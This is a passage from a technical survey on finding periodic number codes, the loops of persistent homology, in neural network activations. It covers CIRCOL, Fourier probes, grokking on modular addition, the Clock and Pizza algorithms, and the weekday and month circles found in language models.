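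Passing the test shows that the angle follows the number, but not that the code repeats. The open 300° arc described earlier, which encodes only size, would pass because its angle rises steadily as the number goes from 0 to 100. We can conclude that a code for ordinary integers is periodic only if the numbers go around the loop at least twice.

### New numbers and other explanations

Numbers from a new range provide a stricter test. A researcher can compute the components, barcode and angles using the numbers 0 to 99, then predict the angles for 100 to 199. If the loop has a period of 10, the angles should repeat every ten numbers, while a code for size would continue along its curve. Testing new prompts is also useful, but it doesn't replace testing new numbers.

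Researchers need to assign angles to new activations without recomputing the barcode. For 657 images of a rotating cube, each a vector of 120,000 values, de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson computed angles for 50 landmark images and interpolated the rest. The resulting angles followed the true rotation. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018) also uses landmarks, with 50 in one example, or 5 per cent of the data. *CANNs* stores the landmarks and the preprocessing basis so that later analyses use the same coordinates. Interpolation can return an angle even for an activation far from the ring, so researchers should also report how far each new point lies from the landmarks.

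A histogram of the angles shows whether the points fill the ring or form a few clusters. For weekdays or last digits, clusters are unavoidable, since nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. If the loop follows the labels, each cluster should contain only one label. Token count and prompt format can together produce a loop of four clusters, like the four prompt templates discussed earlier, but each cluster then contains many different numbers. Using numerals with the same token count in a single format removes this loop.

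A code for the first digit can look like a code with a long period. If a network places the numbers 10 to 99 around a ring by their first digit, the angle makes about one turn, which matches a period near 100. Comparing numbers with the same first digit distinguishes the two codes. From 40 to 49, the angle advances by 3.6° per number in a true code of period 100 but stays constant in a code for the first digit.

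The last digit causes a similar problem in models that split numerals into single digits. The final token of both 17 and 27 is 7, so activations there can repeat every ten numbers without encoding the whole number. To test whether activations encode more than the current token, researchers can record them at a later token or use problems whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

### CIRCOL

A researcher with several possible explanations for a loop can compare them using CIRCOL, a method presented in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026). The user supplies a dictionary of candidate angles, and CIRCOL selects those that best explain the loops in the data.

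For each candidate, CIRCOL takes the shortest signed angular difference along every edge of the complex and projects these differences onto the smoothed cocycle. The resulting coefficient estimates how many full turns the candidate makes during one trip around the loop. The candidate's energy is the sum of its squared differences, weighted to correct for uneven sampling, so a candidate that jumps between neighbouring points has high energy. For a single loop, CIRCOL picks the lowest-energy candidate among those with a non-zero coefficient.

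On the ring of seven numbers, the natural candidates are the angles kn/7:

| Candidate frequency k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Energy relative to k = 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The method would choose 3 or 4, which describe the same circle in opposite directions. This choice depends on the energy because even shuffled labels can have a coefficient of 1. When only neighbours share an edge, the steps of any labelling add up to a whole number of turns. Among labellings with a coefficient of 1, the energy is lowest only if the labels advance evenly.

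Grande and Meilă first tested CIRCOL on a noisy circle with a known angle θ. The candidates θ, 2θ and 3θ had coefficients near 1, 2 and 3, and the energies of 2θ and 3θ were about four and nine times that of θ. Random noise had a non-integer coefficient below 1 and very high energy. On a torus, the method chose the two separate angles over combinations such as their sum. In simulations of three molecules, it selected the bond rotations that explained the loops.

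The most relevant experiment used recordings of head-direction cells, neurons that each fire when a mouse faces a particular direction. CIRCOL gave the tracked head direction a coefficient close to 1. Grande and Meilă then removed that candidate, picked seven cells and built one candidate for each of the 360 possible orders of the cells around a circle. CIRCOL selected the correct order. An order specified in advance would have a 1 in 360 chance of being selected at random, so this is close to a label-permutation test, although it orders neurons rather than data points.

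None of the experiments involves a language model. CIRCOL also needs a clear H1 class to start from, so it can't be used on periodic codes whose loop doesn't appear in the barcode. Grande and Meilă prove that the weighted sums converge to the correct values, but only for noise-free samples of a smooth shape, as both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point grow without limit, and ten digits are far from that limit. With noisy data, an irrelevant candidate can have a small non-zero coefficient, so users need a cut-off to stop CIRCOL from selecting it for its low energy. If the real cause of a loop, such as token length, is missing from the dictionary, CIRCOL can't select it.

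### Fourier power, probes and fitted curves

Most evidence for periodic number codes comes from methods that use the labels from the start. They can find periods that leave no loop in the barcode, but each can also give a positive result without a circle:

| Method | What researchers must supply | What it can find when homology fails | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier power | evenly spaced numbers | several equally strong periods | the code varies periodically along a line |
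| Linear probe for n mod T | the period and labelled examples | remainders encoded in directions with little variance | each remainder has its own unrelated vector |
| Circular probe | the period and labelled examples | a faint circle among stronger features | as above, or there are more dimensions than numbers |
| Fitted helix | the periods and the shape of the curve | a circle hidden by a steep rise | the straight part accounts for most of the fit |

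Fourier power measures how strongly the activations vary at a given period, added up over all coordinates. It would show all three periods in the ten-digit code with equal amplitudes, even though that code has no H1 bar. Fu and colleagues also found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The count gives each number a single value, so the points lie on a line and can't form a loop.

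Their comparison of two networks trained on the same text shows a further problem. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more Fourier power at period 10 than a transformer. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, recovered the last digit from the LSTM no better than chance. For the transformer it scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit were too scattered for the probe to tell the digits apart. That scatter also affects the distances between points, so persistent homology would probably miss the period too.

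A successful linear probe doesn't establish a circle either. If each of the ten last digits has its own vector and all ten are equally far apart, the probe can be perfect even though the points don't form a loop. A circular probe, which learns a linear map from activations to cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), can turn these ten vectors into a ring, as can the fitted planes discussed earlier. Persistent homology has an advantage here because it would find no ring among them. However, a probe can detect a small circle that the barcode misses because of larger, unrelated differences.

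A helix fit models each activation as a constant plus a multiple of n plus cosine and sine terms. It handles a steep rise well, but a high share of explained variance isn't evidence of a circle, because the rise alone can explain most of the variance. It accounts for 89 per cent in the earlier helix with a rise of 0.1 per integer. Researchers should therefore report how much the cosine and sine terms improve predictions of the activations for numbers left out of the fit.

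Tang and colleagues used both Fourier analysis and persistent homology on networks trained on addition modulo 197. They used Fourier analysis to identify the dominant frequencies, then measured how well the network's outputs performed with only those frequencies and without them. The longest bar in the persistent homology grew at about the same stage of training. The two methods agreed, but in this comparison homology found no periodic code that Fourier analysis missed. A long bar also does not show that the network uses those frequencies.

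### Loop statistics without a named loop

Several studies compute H1 bars from language models, but they summarise whole barcodes to compare models, inputs or stages of training. None assigns an angle to a loop or matches it to a number.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared the activations of six language models on ordinary inputs and on inputs with hidden malicious instructions. They reduced each barcode to 41 statistics, such as the number of bars and their average length. The malicious inputs generally produced fewer but longer-lived loops, and a simple classifier separated the two kinds of point cloud perfectly. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* applied the same 41 statistics to models during fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). In 11 of 12 combinations of model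 and training goal, a larger share of the change in the H1 barcodes occurred in the first third of training than expected by chance.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, followed holes from layer to layer. Zigzag persistence allows simplices to disappear as well as appear, so it can track a hole while the points move. The holes were most stable in the middle layers, and removing layers from stable regions preserved performance on a standard knowledge test. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, combined hole counts into a complexity score that gives higher-dimensional holes more weight. *TIPS* (2026) computed barcodes from the tokens of individual questions.

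These results aren't evidence for or against periodic number codes, because the points are prompts or tokens with no number attached. Without number labels, we can't compare numbers with angles or run a label-permutation test. The statistics also pool all the bars in a cloud, so one long bar from a number code could have little effect on them.

Changes in H1 statistics may not mainly reflect loops. In Fay and colleagues' data, the most informative statistic was the average scale at which separate pieces of the cloud join, which measures how spread out the activations are. Many of the loop statistics correlated strongly with this average. Fay and colleagues say they do not try to interpret the loops.

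## Loops in networks trained on modular addition

Researchers have applied persistent homology more directly to modular addition than to any other numerical task. The networks are small, every number has its own token, and other methods have already revealed the code the networks learn, so we can check the barcodes against it. Uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

### Grokking and the Fourier solution

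Researchers train such a network on some of the p² pairs (a, b), with their answers, and keep the rest as a test set. The network often memorises the training pairs quickly while its test accuracy stays near chance. Much later, its test accuracy climbs steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers learn in this task. The networks turn addition into rotation around a circle, as described at the start. For a circle of frequency k, they give each candidate answer c the score

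cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing Fourier components from the network.

With a single frequency k, the best wrong answer modulo 59 scores only 0.006 less than the correct one. If the network adds up the scores for the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the gap grows to 1.06. Using several frequencies therefore makes the answer much more reliable, although it also shortens the bars in the barcode.

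Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The Fourier mechanism grows gradually during circuit formation, and the network removes its memorised answers during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that grokking happens during cleanup, and that the components responsible for it arise before the sharp change in test loss. Until the network removes them, the memorised answers act as noise and spoil the general algorithm's output.

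Multiplication modulo a prime works in a similar way once we put the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that trained networks use this ordering. If the numbers are kept in their usual order, Fourier analysis spreads the representation over many frequencies, which had made the algorithm for multiplication look different from the one for addition and harder to interpret.

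Persistent homology should have an advantage here because researchers don't need to guess the ordering first. The barcode doesn't depend on the labels, so a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 has the same bar as one in the usual order.

### A longer bar after generalisation

Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with three hidden layers on addition modulo p, where p was 113, 149 or 197. An MLP is a network of plain layers without attention. The training set contained 20, 25 or 30 per cent of the pairs. For each setting, they trained five networks from different random starting weights for 60,000 steps and saved each network every 500 steps. They centred and normalised the embedding vectors of all p numbers before computing the barcode.

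The results for p = 197 were as follows, with persistence measured as death minus birth:

| Embedding | Statistic | Before grokking | After grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | longest H1 bar | about 0.08 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Transformer | total H1 persistence | about 20 | 30–50 |
| MLP | longest H1 bar | about 0.08 | 0.29–0.35 |
| MLP | total H1 persistence | about 20 | 30–70 |

The longest bar grew when the network generalised, which happened after 15,000 to 20,000 steps in transformers trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and after 35,000 to 45,000 steps in those trained on 20 per cent. The pattern was the same for the smaller moduli. In the third hidden layer of the MLP, the longest bar reached 0.4 to 0.5.

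These bars are much shorter than a perfect circle's. If normalisation gives the vectors a typical length of 1, 197 numbers evenly spaced around a circle would produce a bar with persistence 1.71. The code with three equal frequencies modulo 59, scaled to the same size, has two long bars of 0.38 and 0.43. Several frequencies plus noise therefore explain the observed values more easily than a single ring does. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' Fourier analysis, which found a few dominant frequencies.

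The rise in total persistence is weak evidence for a circle. After grokking, the longest bar in the transformer's embedding makes up only 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the total, compared with 0.4 per cent before. The total rose by at least 10 while the longest bar rose by less than 0.2, so nearly all of the increase came from other bars. If the embedding had become a perfect circle, the total would have fallen from 20 to 1.71, because a circle has only one bar.

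The longest bar could also grow even if no ring forms. Tang and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension of the transformer's hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. This dimension fell from 20–25 to about 5 at the grokking step. Loops that arise by chance have short bars in high dimensions, so if the embedding is compressed in the same way, their bars get longer too.

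Tang and colleagues give no p-value for the longest bar that would rule this out. A suitable test would generate surrogates with matched covariance separately for each saved network, so that the surrogates after grokking are as compressed as the embedding. The permutation test for two groups of barcodes could separately test whether networks that grok differ from those that don't. With five networks in each group, it could give a p-value as low as 0.008.

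#### Corrupted labels and images of digits

Tang and colleagues did include two controls. In the first, they shuffled some of the training answers among the training pairs and left the test answers intact. Transformers still grokked with up to 10 per cent of the answers shuffled, but not with 20 per cent or more. The table gives the average rank correlation between test accuracy and three statistics of the transformer's embedding:

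| Share of answers shuffled | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest H1 bar | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Total H1 persistence | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Total H0 persistence | −0.75 | −0.71 | −0.87 | −0.91 | −0.20 |

The disappearance of the correlation at 20 per cent corruption proves little, because if test accuracy stays near zero throughout training, it barely varies and there is almost nothing for the bar's length to correlate with. The curves are better evidence. They show that the longest bar grows less as corruption increases, and at high enough corruption doesn't grow at all. This rules out long training alone as the cause of the growth, but not compression, since a network that never generalises may not compress its embedding either.

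Total H0 persistence, which measures how far apart the pieces of the cloud are before they join, tracks accuracy at least about as closely as the longest loop does. The points therefore move closer together when the network groks, whether or not they form a ring.

Total H1 persistence is an unreliable indicator of accuracy. With 10 per cent of the answers shuffled, its correlation with accuracy averages 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.51. In MLPs trained on intact answers, the average correlation is negative in every layer, from −0.36 in the embedding to −0.72 in the third hidden layer, although total persistence in the embedding rises for p = 197. For p = 149, the total in the third hidden layer fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10 while the longest bar grew. Tang and colleagues interpret this as fewer, stronger loops replacing many weak ones.

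The second control used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which have no natural cyclic order. The longest bar grew slowly, without a jump, and no single loop came to dominate. However, test accuracy also rose gradually, so the barcode may have lacked a jump only because learning did. Composing permutations would be a better comparison, because networks grok that task too but its answers don't lie on a single cycle.

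#### Does the loop come before or after the accuracy?

In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the barcode did. This lag is only two checkpoints, so the estimate is coarse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network first learns to compute the answers correctly and only later reorganises its representation. In the MLPs, accuracy and the barcode changed at about the same time.

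This order seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the Fourier mechanism grows before test performance jumps. One explanation is that the circles already exist but are hidden by noise left over from memorisation. This noise can shorten the bar even if the network can already compute the answer from a few clean directions. The loop would then appear in the barcode only after cleanup had removed enough of the noise. If so, a longer bar is a sign of grokking but comes too late to predict it.

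#### Two other measurements

Zhang and colleagues reported a similar rise in the longest bar in March 2026, two months before Tang and colleagues. They used arithmetic modulo 97 and a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2. The longest bar in the embedding was negligible before grokking and then rose sharply above that of a random point cloud. They give no p-value either, and a random cloud that doesn't match the covariance of the embedding is a weak baseline.

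Zhang and colleagues' check on the order of the numbers is more informative. After grokking, the correlation between each number and its angle around the ring came close to 1. They also measured how far the code for a + b was from the code obtained by combining those for a and b, and this error fell to nearly zero. However, the angle matches the number only if the frequency is 1 or 96. Networks usually learn other frequencies, so the correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether Zhang and colleagues first relabelled the numbers to suit the frequency.

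Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) found a change in the opposite direction in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*. They trained 12 two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 and 113, recorded activations for 300 test pairs, and added up the persistence of all H1 bars. The total fell across grokking in ten networks, by up to 90.1, and rose slightly in the other two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

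The longest bar could still have grown during these falls, because Sun and colleagues reported only total persistence. The total may have fallen because they examined activations for pairs of numbers deep in the network, where pairs with the same answer may move together and close the gaps that loops need. Scale may also explain the falls, since Sun and colleagues used raw activations and every bar would shrink if the activations did. They note that they haven't shown that the pattern holds after normalisation. In Tang and colleagues' normalised data, total persistence in the transformer's second layer rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80.

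### The Clock and the Pizza

The next use of persistent homology came from a dispute about whether all these networks compute modular addition in the same way. Zhong and colleagues studied two one-layer transformers that differed in their attention, the step that combines information from different token positions. In the standard version, the network computes how much weight each token gets. In the other version, the weights are fixed, so attention just adds the vectors for a and b.

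Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm in the first network the Clock, since it adds the two angles as Nanda and colleagues had described. This requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which learned attention makes possible. The second network used a different algorithm, the Pizza. The sum of two points on the circle is

2 cos((θa − θb)/2) × (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2)),

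where θa = 2πka/p and θb = 2πkb/p. The sum vector thus lies at half the angle of the answer, or directly opposite. To double that angle, the network uses absolute values, with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Combinations of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, can easily compute absolute values.

The length of the sum vector depends on how far apart a and b are, and so does the score. The Pizza's score for the answer c is

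|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

while the Clock's score lacks the first factor. After Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75.4 per cent.

They also defined two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the output responds the same way to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It was 99 per cent for the Pizza and 33 per cent for the Clock. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

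The Pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their vector sum is then close to zero. In this network, a second set of circles at twice the frequency partly compensated, since numbers opposite each other on the original circles lie close together on these. The three main circles reached 99.7 per cent accuracy with the rest of the network's structure in place, and the three extra ones only 16.7 per cent.

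A network that reads a single disc cannot avoid this weakness, for a topological reason. The sums Ea + Eb fill a disc whose rim consists of the pairs with a = b. Each trip around the rim takes the answer, 2a, around its own circle twice. No continuous function from the disc to the answer's circle can do this on the rim, so the output has to shrink to zero somewhere. It does so at the centre, where Ea and Eb point in opposite directions and cancel. A torus avoids the problem because it keeps a and b on separate circles, so the angle θa + θb is defined and continuous everywhere.

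### Disc or torus

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two transformers don't learn different algorithms after all. It compares them with two MLPs that receive the embeddings directly. MLP-Add receives the sum of the two embedding vectors, and MLP-Concat receives both side by side. All the networks add modulo 59.

The argument concerns pre-activations, the values that neurons compute before applying ReLU. In the first layer, most of them are close to

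cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR),

where each neuron has its own two phases, φL for the first number and φR for the second. Expanding the cosines gives

cos θa cos φL − sin θa sin φL + cos θb cos φR − sin θb sin φR.

If the two phases of every neuron are equal, we can write φ for both and collect terms:

(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

Every neuron then computes a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, so the cloud of all pairs lies in a plane however many neurons there are. Its shape is the Pizza's disc. If φL and φR vary independently, the four quantities cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb remain separate, and with at least four neurons the cloud is a torus, possibly stretched. By the theorem, these shapes occur with probability 1 when the phases come from a continuous distribution rather than a few fixed values.

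The theorem divides networks into two classes, but the transition between them is gradual. If φL and φR differ by 0.2 radians (about 11°), with the sign of the difference chosen at random for each neuron, the cloud is technically a torus, but two of its four dimensions are only a tenth as wide as the others. Its loops can be so small that the barcode looks like that of a disc.

To measure the phases, the researchers trained 703 networks of each type with a single hidden layer and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. If the phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. For most neurons in MLP-Add and both transformers, the pair was on or near that line, while the pairs for MLP-Concat were spread widely. The researchers also examined two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, a Clock and a Pizza. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per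 cent of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, and the points formed the same disc.

#### Betti numbers by layer

For deeper networks, the researchers turned to persistent homology. They trained 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers, and computed Betti numbers from the 3,481 points for all pairs (a, b):

| Network | First layer | Later layers and output |
|---|---|---|
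| MLP-Add and both transformers | mostly discs | discs or circles |
| MLP-Concat | torus | circle |

These results match the theorem. A disc has no loop, so networks that start with one have to create a loop in later layers, whereas MLP-Concat only has to merge the two loops of its torus into one. The transformers with learned and fixed attention had nearly the same distribution of shapes, although learned attention produced fewer discs in the intermediate stages.

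Some outputs also appeared to be discs, but every one that the researchers checked by hand had a small hole that the method had missed. The Pizza formula shows how small such a hole can be. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, so the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| never reaches zero. Its smallest value is 0.027, so the hole's radius is 2.7 per cent of the outer radius. If the outer radius is 1, the corresponding bar runs from 0.003 to 0.047.

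Whether this counts as a loop depends on how we measure it. Its persistence is 0.044, compared with 1.64 for a full-size circle, but its persistence ratio is 16.4, the same as the circle's. The disc in the first layer has an equally small hole relative to its size, because its points lie on rings with the same relative radii. For ideal Pizza networks, a cut-off based on persistence would therefore classify both the first layer and the output as discs, while one based on the ratio would classify both as circles. When a trained network changes from a disc to a clear circle, its hole must have become wider than the formula predicts, so its output depends less on a − b than an ideal Pizza network's does.

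#### How similar are the two transformers?

There is good evidence that both transformers use the same first-layer shapes, but the claim that they implement the same algorithm goes beyond this. The study compares architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. For the pairs that activate neurons most strongly, the discrepancy between the two transformers is 0.034, which is small but statistically significant, while MLP-Concat differs from the other three architectures by 0.17 to 0.29.

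The two transformers are less alike on Zhong and colleagues' measures. For gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between them is 0.78, not far below the 0.97 to 1.35 between the other architectures. For distance irrelevance, it is only 0.21, compared with 0.71 to 1.25. The study reports that neither measure separates the two transformers in every case. It also finds that some neurons in the transformer with learned attention respond directly to the sum a + b, as the Clock requires, but it describes attention as a weak source of the multiplication the Clock needs. A reasonable reading is that learned attention adds some of the Clock's computation to a first layer that mostly has the shape of the Pizza's disc.

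In this study, the researchers applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each neuron's responses to all 3,481 pairs and grouped the neurons by their strongest frequency before computing any barcode, so persistent homology did not discover the periodic code. They then used barcodes to distinguish between a disc, a torus and a circle within each group. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues separated the frequencies this way, so their loops are more independent evidence of a ring, but their bars are harder to interpret.

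Untrained networks would be a useful control for the grouped analysis. Every neuron has a strongest frequency, even if its responses are random, so researchers could sort untrained neurons the same way and check whether the groups ever produce the Betti numbers of a disc or torus.

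## Circles of weekdays and months in language models

The best-known circles in pretrained language models represent weekdays and months. Researchers found them with principal components, linear probes and interventions, and none of the five studies discussed here bases its conclusions on persistent homology. Researchers disagree about why the circles exist, whether models calculate with them, and whether the space between two neighbouring days means anything. An H1 bar could help resolve some of these disputes but not others. Uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

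### From dictionary directions to circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that language models represent every concept along a single direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks with large dictionaries of directions, as Setlur did in his unsuccessful search with barcodes. Training penalises an autoencoder for using several directions at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many directions spread around it. Neighbouring directions point almost the same way, so grouping similar ones should recover the plane of the circle.

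Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions in layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the first four principal components of about 500 groups by eye. They found three groups with items in order around a circle, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was more like a cone, and the circle was usually clearest in the second and third components. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear example.

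Choosing the best plane by eye does not explain why the labels appear in calendar order. Four components give six planes, and seven labels have 360 circular orders, ignoring direction. If the weekdays were placed at random, the chance of finding them in calendar order in at least one plane would be less than 2 per cent. For the twelve months, it would be below one in three million.

Engels and colleagues also wanted a test for features that can't be split into single directions. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate its axes so that one of two things happens:

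- The two coordinates a and b become statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The separability index is the smallest mutual information I(a; b) over all rotations, so a low value means that the feature splits.
- The feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around some line, so a high value means that the feature splits.

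A circle should do well on both tests, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and no narrow band contains most of the points. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two indices, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months fell to 105th when the indices were combined in another way.

Neither index tests for a hole, so seven tight clusters at random places in a plane, or points along a U-shaped curve, could also score well. A barcode would test for a hole without requiring a choice of plane.

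### Changing the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The weekday task has 49 combinations and the month task 144:

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

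GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the tasks, so a circle alone isn't enough for a model to calculate with it. The two larger models failed when the same problems appeared as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

To replace the starting day inside the model, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a circular probe to these, with the weekdays in calendar order. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they wrote Thursday's position on the circle into the activation and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They measured how much the model's score for the new answer rose relative to its score for the old answer. They did this for 294 changes of weekday and 1,584 changes of month.

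In early layers, changing the activation only within this plane had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

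Engels and colleagues found the autoencoder's plane without using the task, so it provides a further check. Intervening in this plane at layer 8 of Mistral put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, intervening in the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, but using the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

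These experiments show that two dimensions are enough to set the model's starting day, but not that the model reaches the answer by rotating around the circle. Any plane that keeps the seven days apart could carry the same information. A useful control would fit the circle with the days in shuffled order. If writing to that circle worked equally well, the effect would not depend on calendar order.

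The leading components showed no circle for the answer. After Engels and colleagues subtracted everything they could predict separately from the starting day and from the number of days added, the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

### A circle from word counts

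Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles starting from word statistics rather than any calculation of dates. They use how often two words occur near each other in text, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. For months, this depends mainly on the interval between them, so that January and February, for example, appear together more than January and July do.

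Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. If we write the values for all pairs of months in a 12 × 12 table, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always cosines and sines. Since these models learn the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, the months receive coordinates that vary once a year, twice a year and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. With many evenly spaced words, the circle that goes round n times a year then has a radius proportional to

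√(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)),

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The once-a-year circle is the largest, so it appears in the first two principal components. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model.

The theory also predicts a barcode with a single H1 bar. The distance between two months grows with the interval between them, so months one apart join first, then months two apart, as in a regular twelve-sided polygon. But the bar's persistence ratio is at most 1.71, about half the polygon's 3.35, because the faster circles make all the distances more similar. For seven weekdays with the same kind of fall-off, the limit is 1.41, compared with 2.25 for a regular seven-sided polygon. Keeping only the first two components restores the regular polygon's ratio, so a two-dimensional plot makes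 the circle look cleaner than it is in the complete activation.

Unlike weekdays and months, years do not repeat in a cycle. Engels and colleagues nevertheless described the representation of twentieth-century years as circular, whereas the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open curve for historical years. In the theory's idealised embedding, the distance between two years keeps growing with the interval between them, so the barcode has no H1 bar. The same curve may bend enough to look closed when projected onto two principal components. Computing the barcode in the full space and again in two components would show whether the apparent circle comes from the projection.

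#### Months without each other

The circle doesn't even depend on months appearing near each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month entries from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.)

The missing information can be recovered from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months restored their order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. Karkada and colleagues prove that if many words depend on the time of year, the leading eigenvectors come from all of them together. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months then hardly changes the result.

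A word embedding is a table of vectors, with no layers that could add four months to January. The circle in a language model could therefore be a by-product of learning which words go together, but the model could still use it. Karkada and colleagues themselves say that models exploit this geometry, and the interventions on the starting day support this claim. An H1 bar doesn't show why a circle formed or whether the model uses it.

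### Adding first and wrapping around later

*Arithmetic in the Wild* tests the use of the circle more directly, in Llama-3.1-8B. When the number added did not exceed one cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of month questions, 92 per cent of weekday questions and 97 per cent of hour questions. The researchers trained a search procedure to find small subspaces of the activation that hold the starting month, the number of months added or the answer. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

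At the final token, the starting month and the number added were both available just before the MLP in layer 18, where swapping either one produced the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available instead. The same change occurred at layer 18 for ordinary addition.

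The next experiment copied the answer from one kind of question to another. When the answer to "six months after August" was copied into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14. Across such experiments, it gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never gave a month. In the opposite direction, copying the answer from 6 + 8 into a month question produced February, with about the model's usual accuracy on months.

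The model distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both mean September and would have the same position on a circle of period 12. This is strong evidence against a calculation on the month circle. Even when the model gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the copied answer was the correct total (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases.

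Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's MLP, do most of the layer's addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others lowered it only to 86 per cent. The model also uses most of these neurons, which have decimal periods, for months, weekdays and hours.

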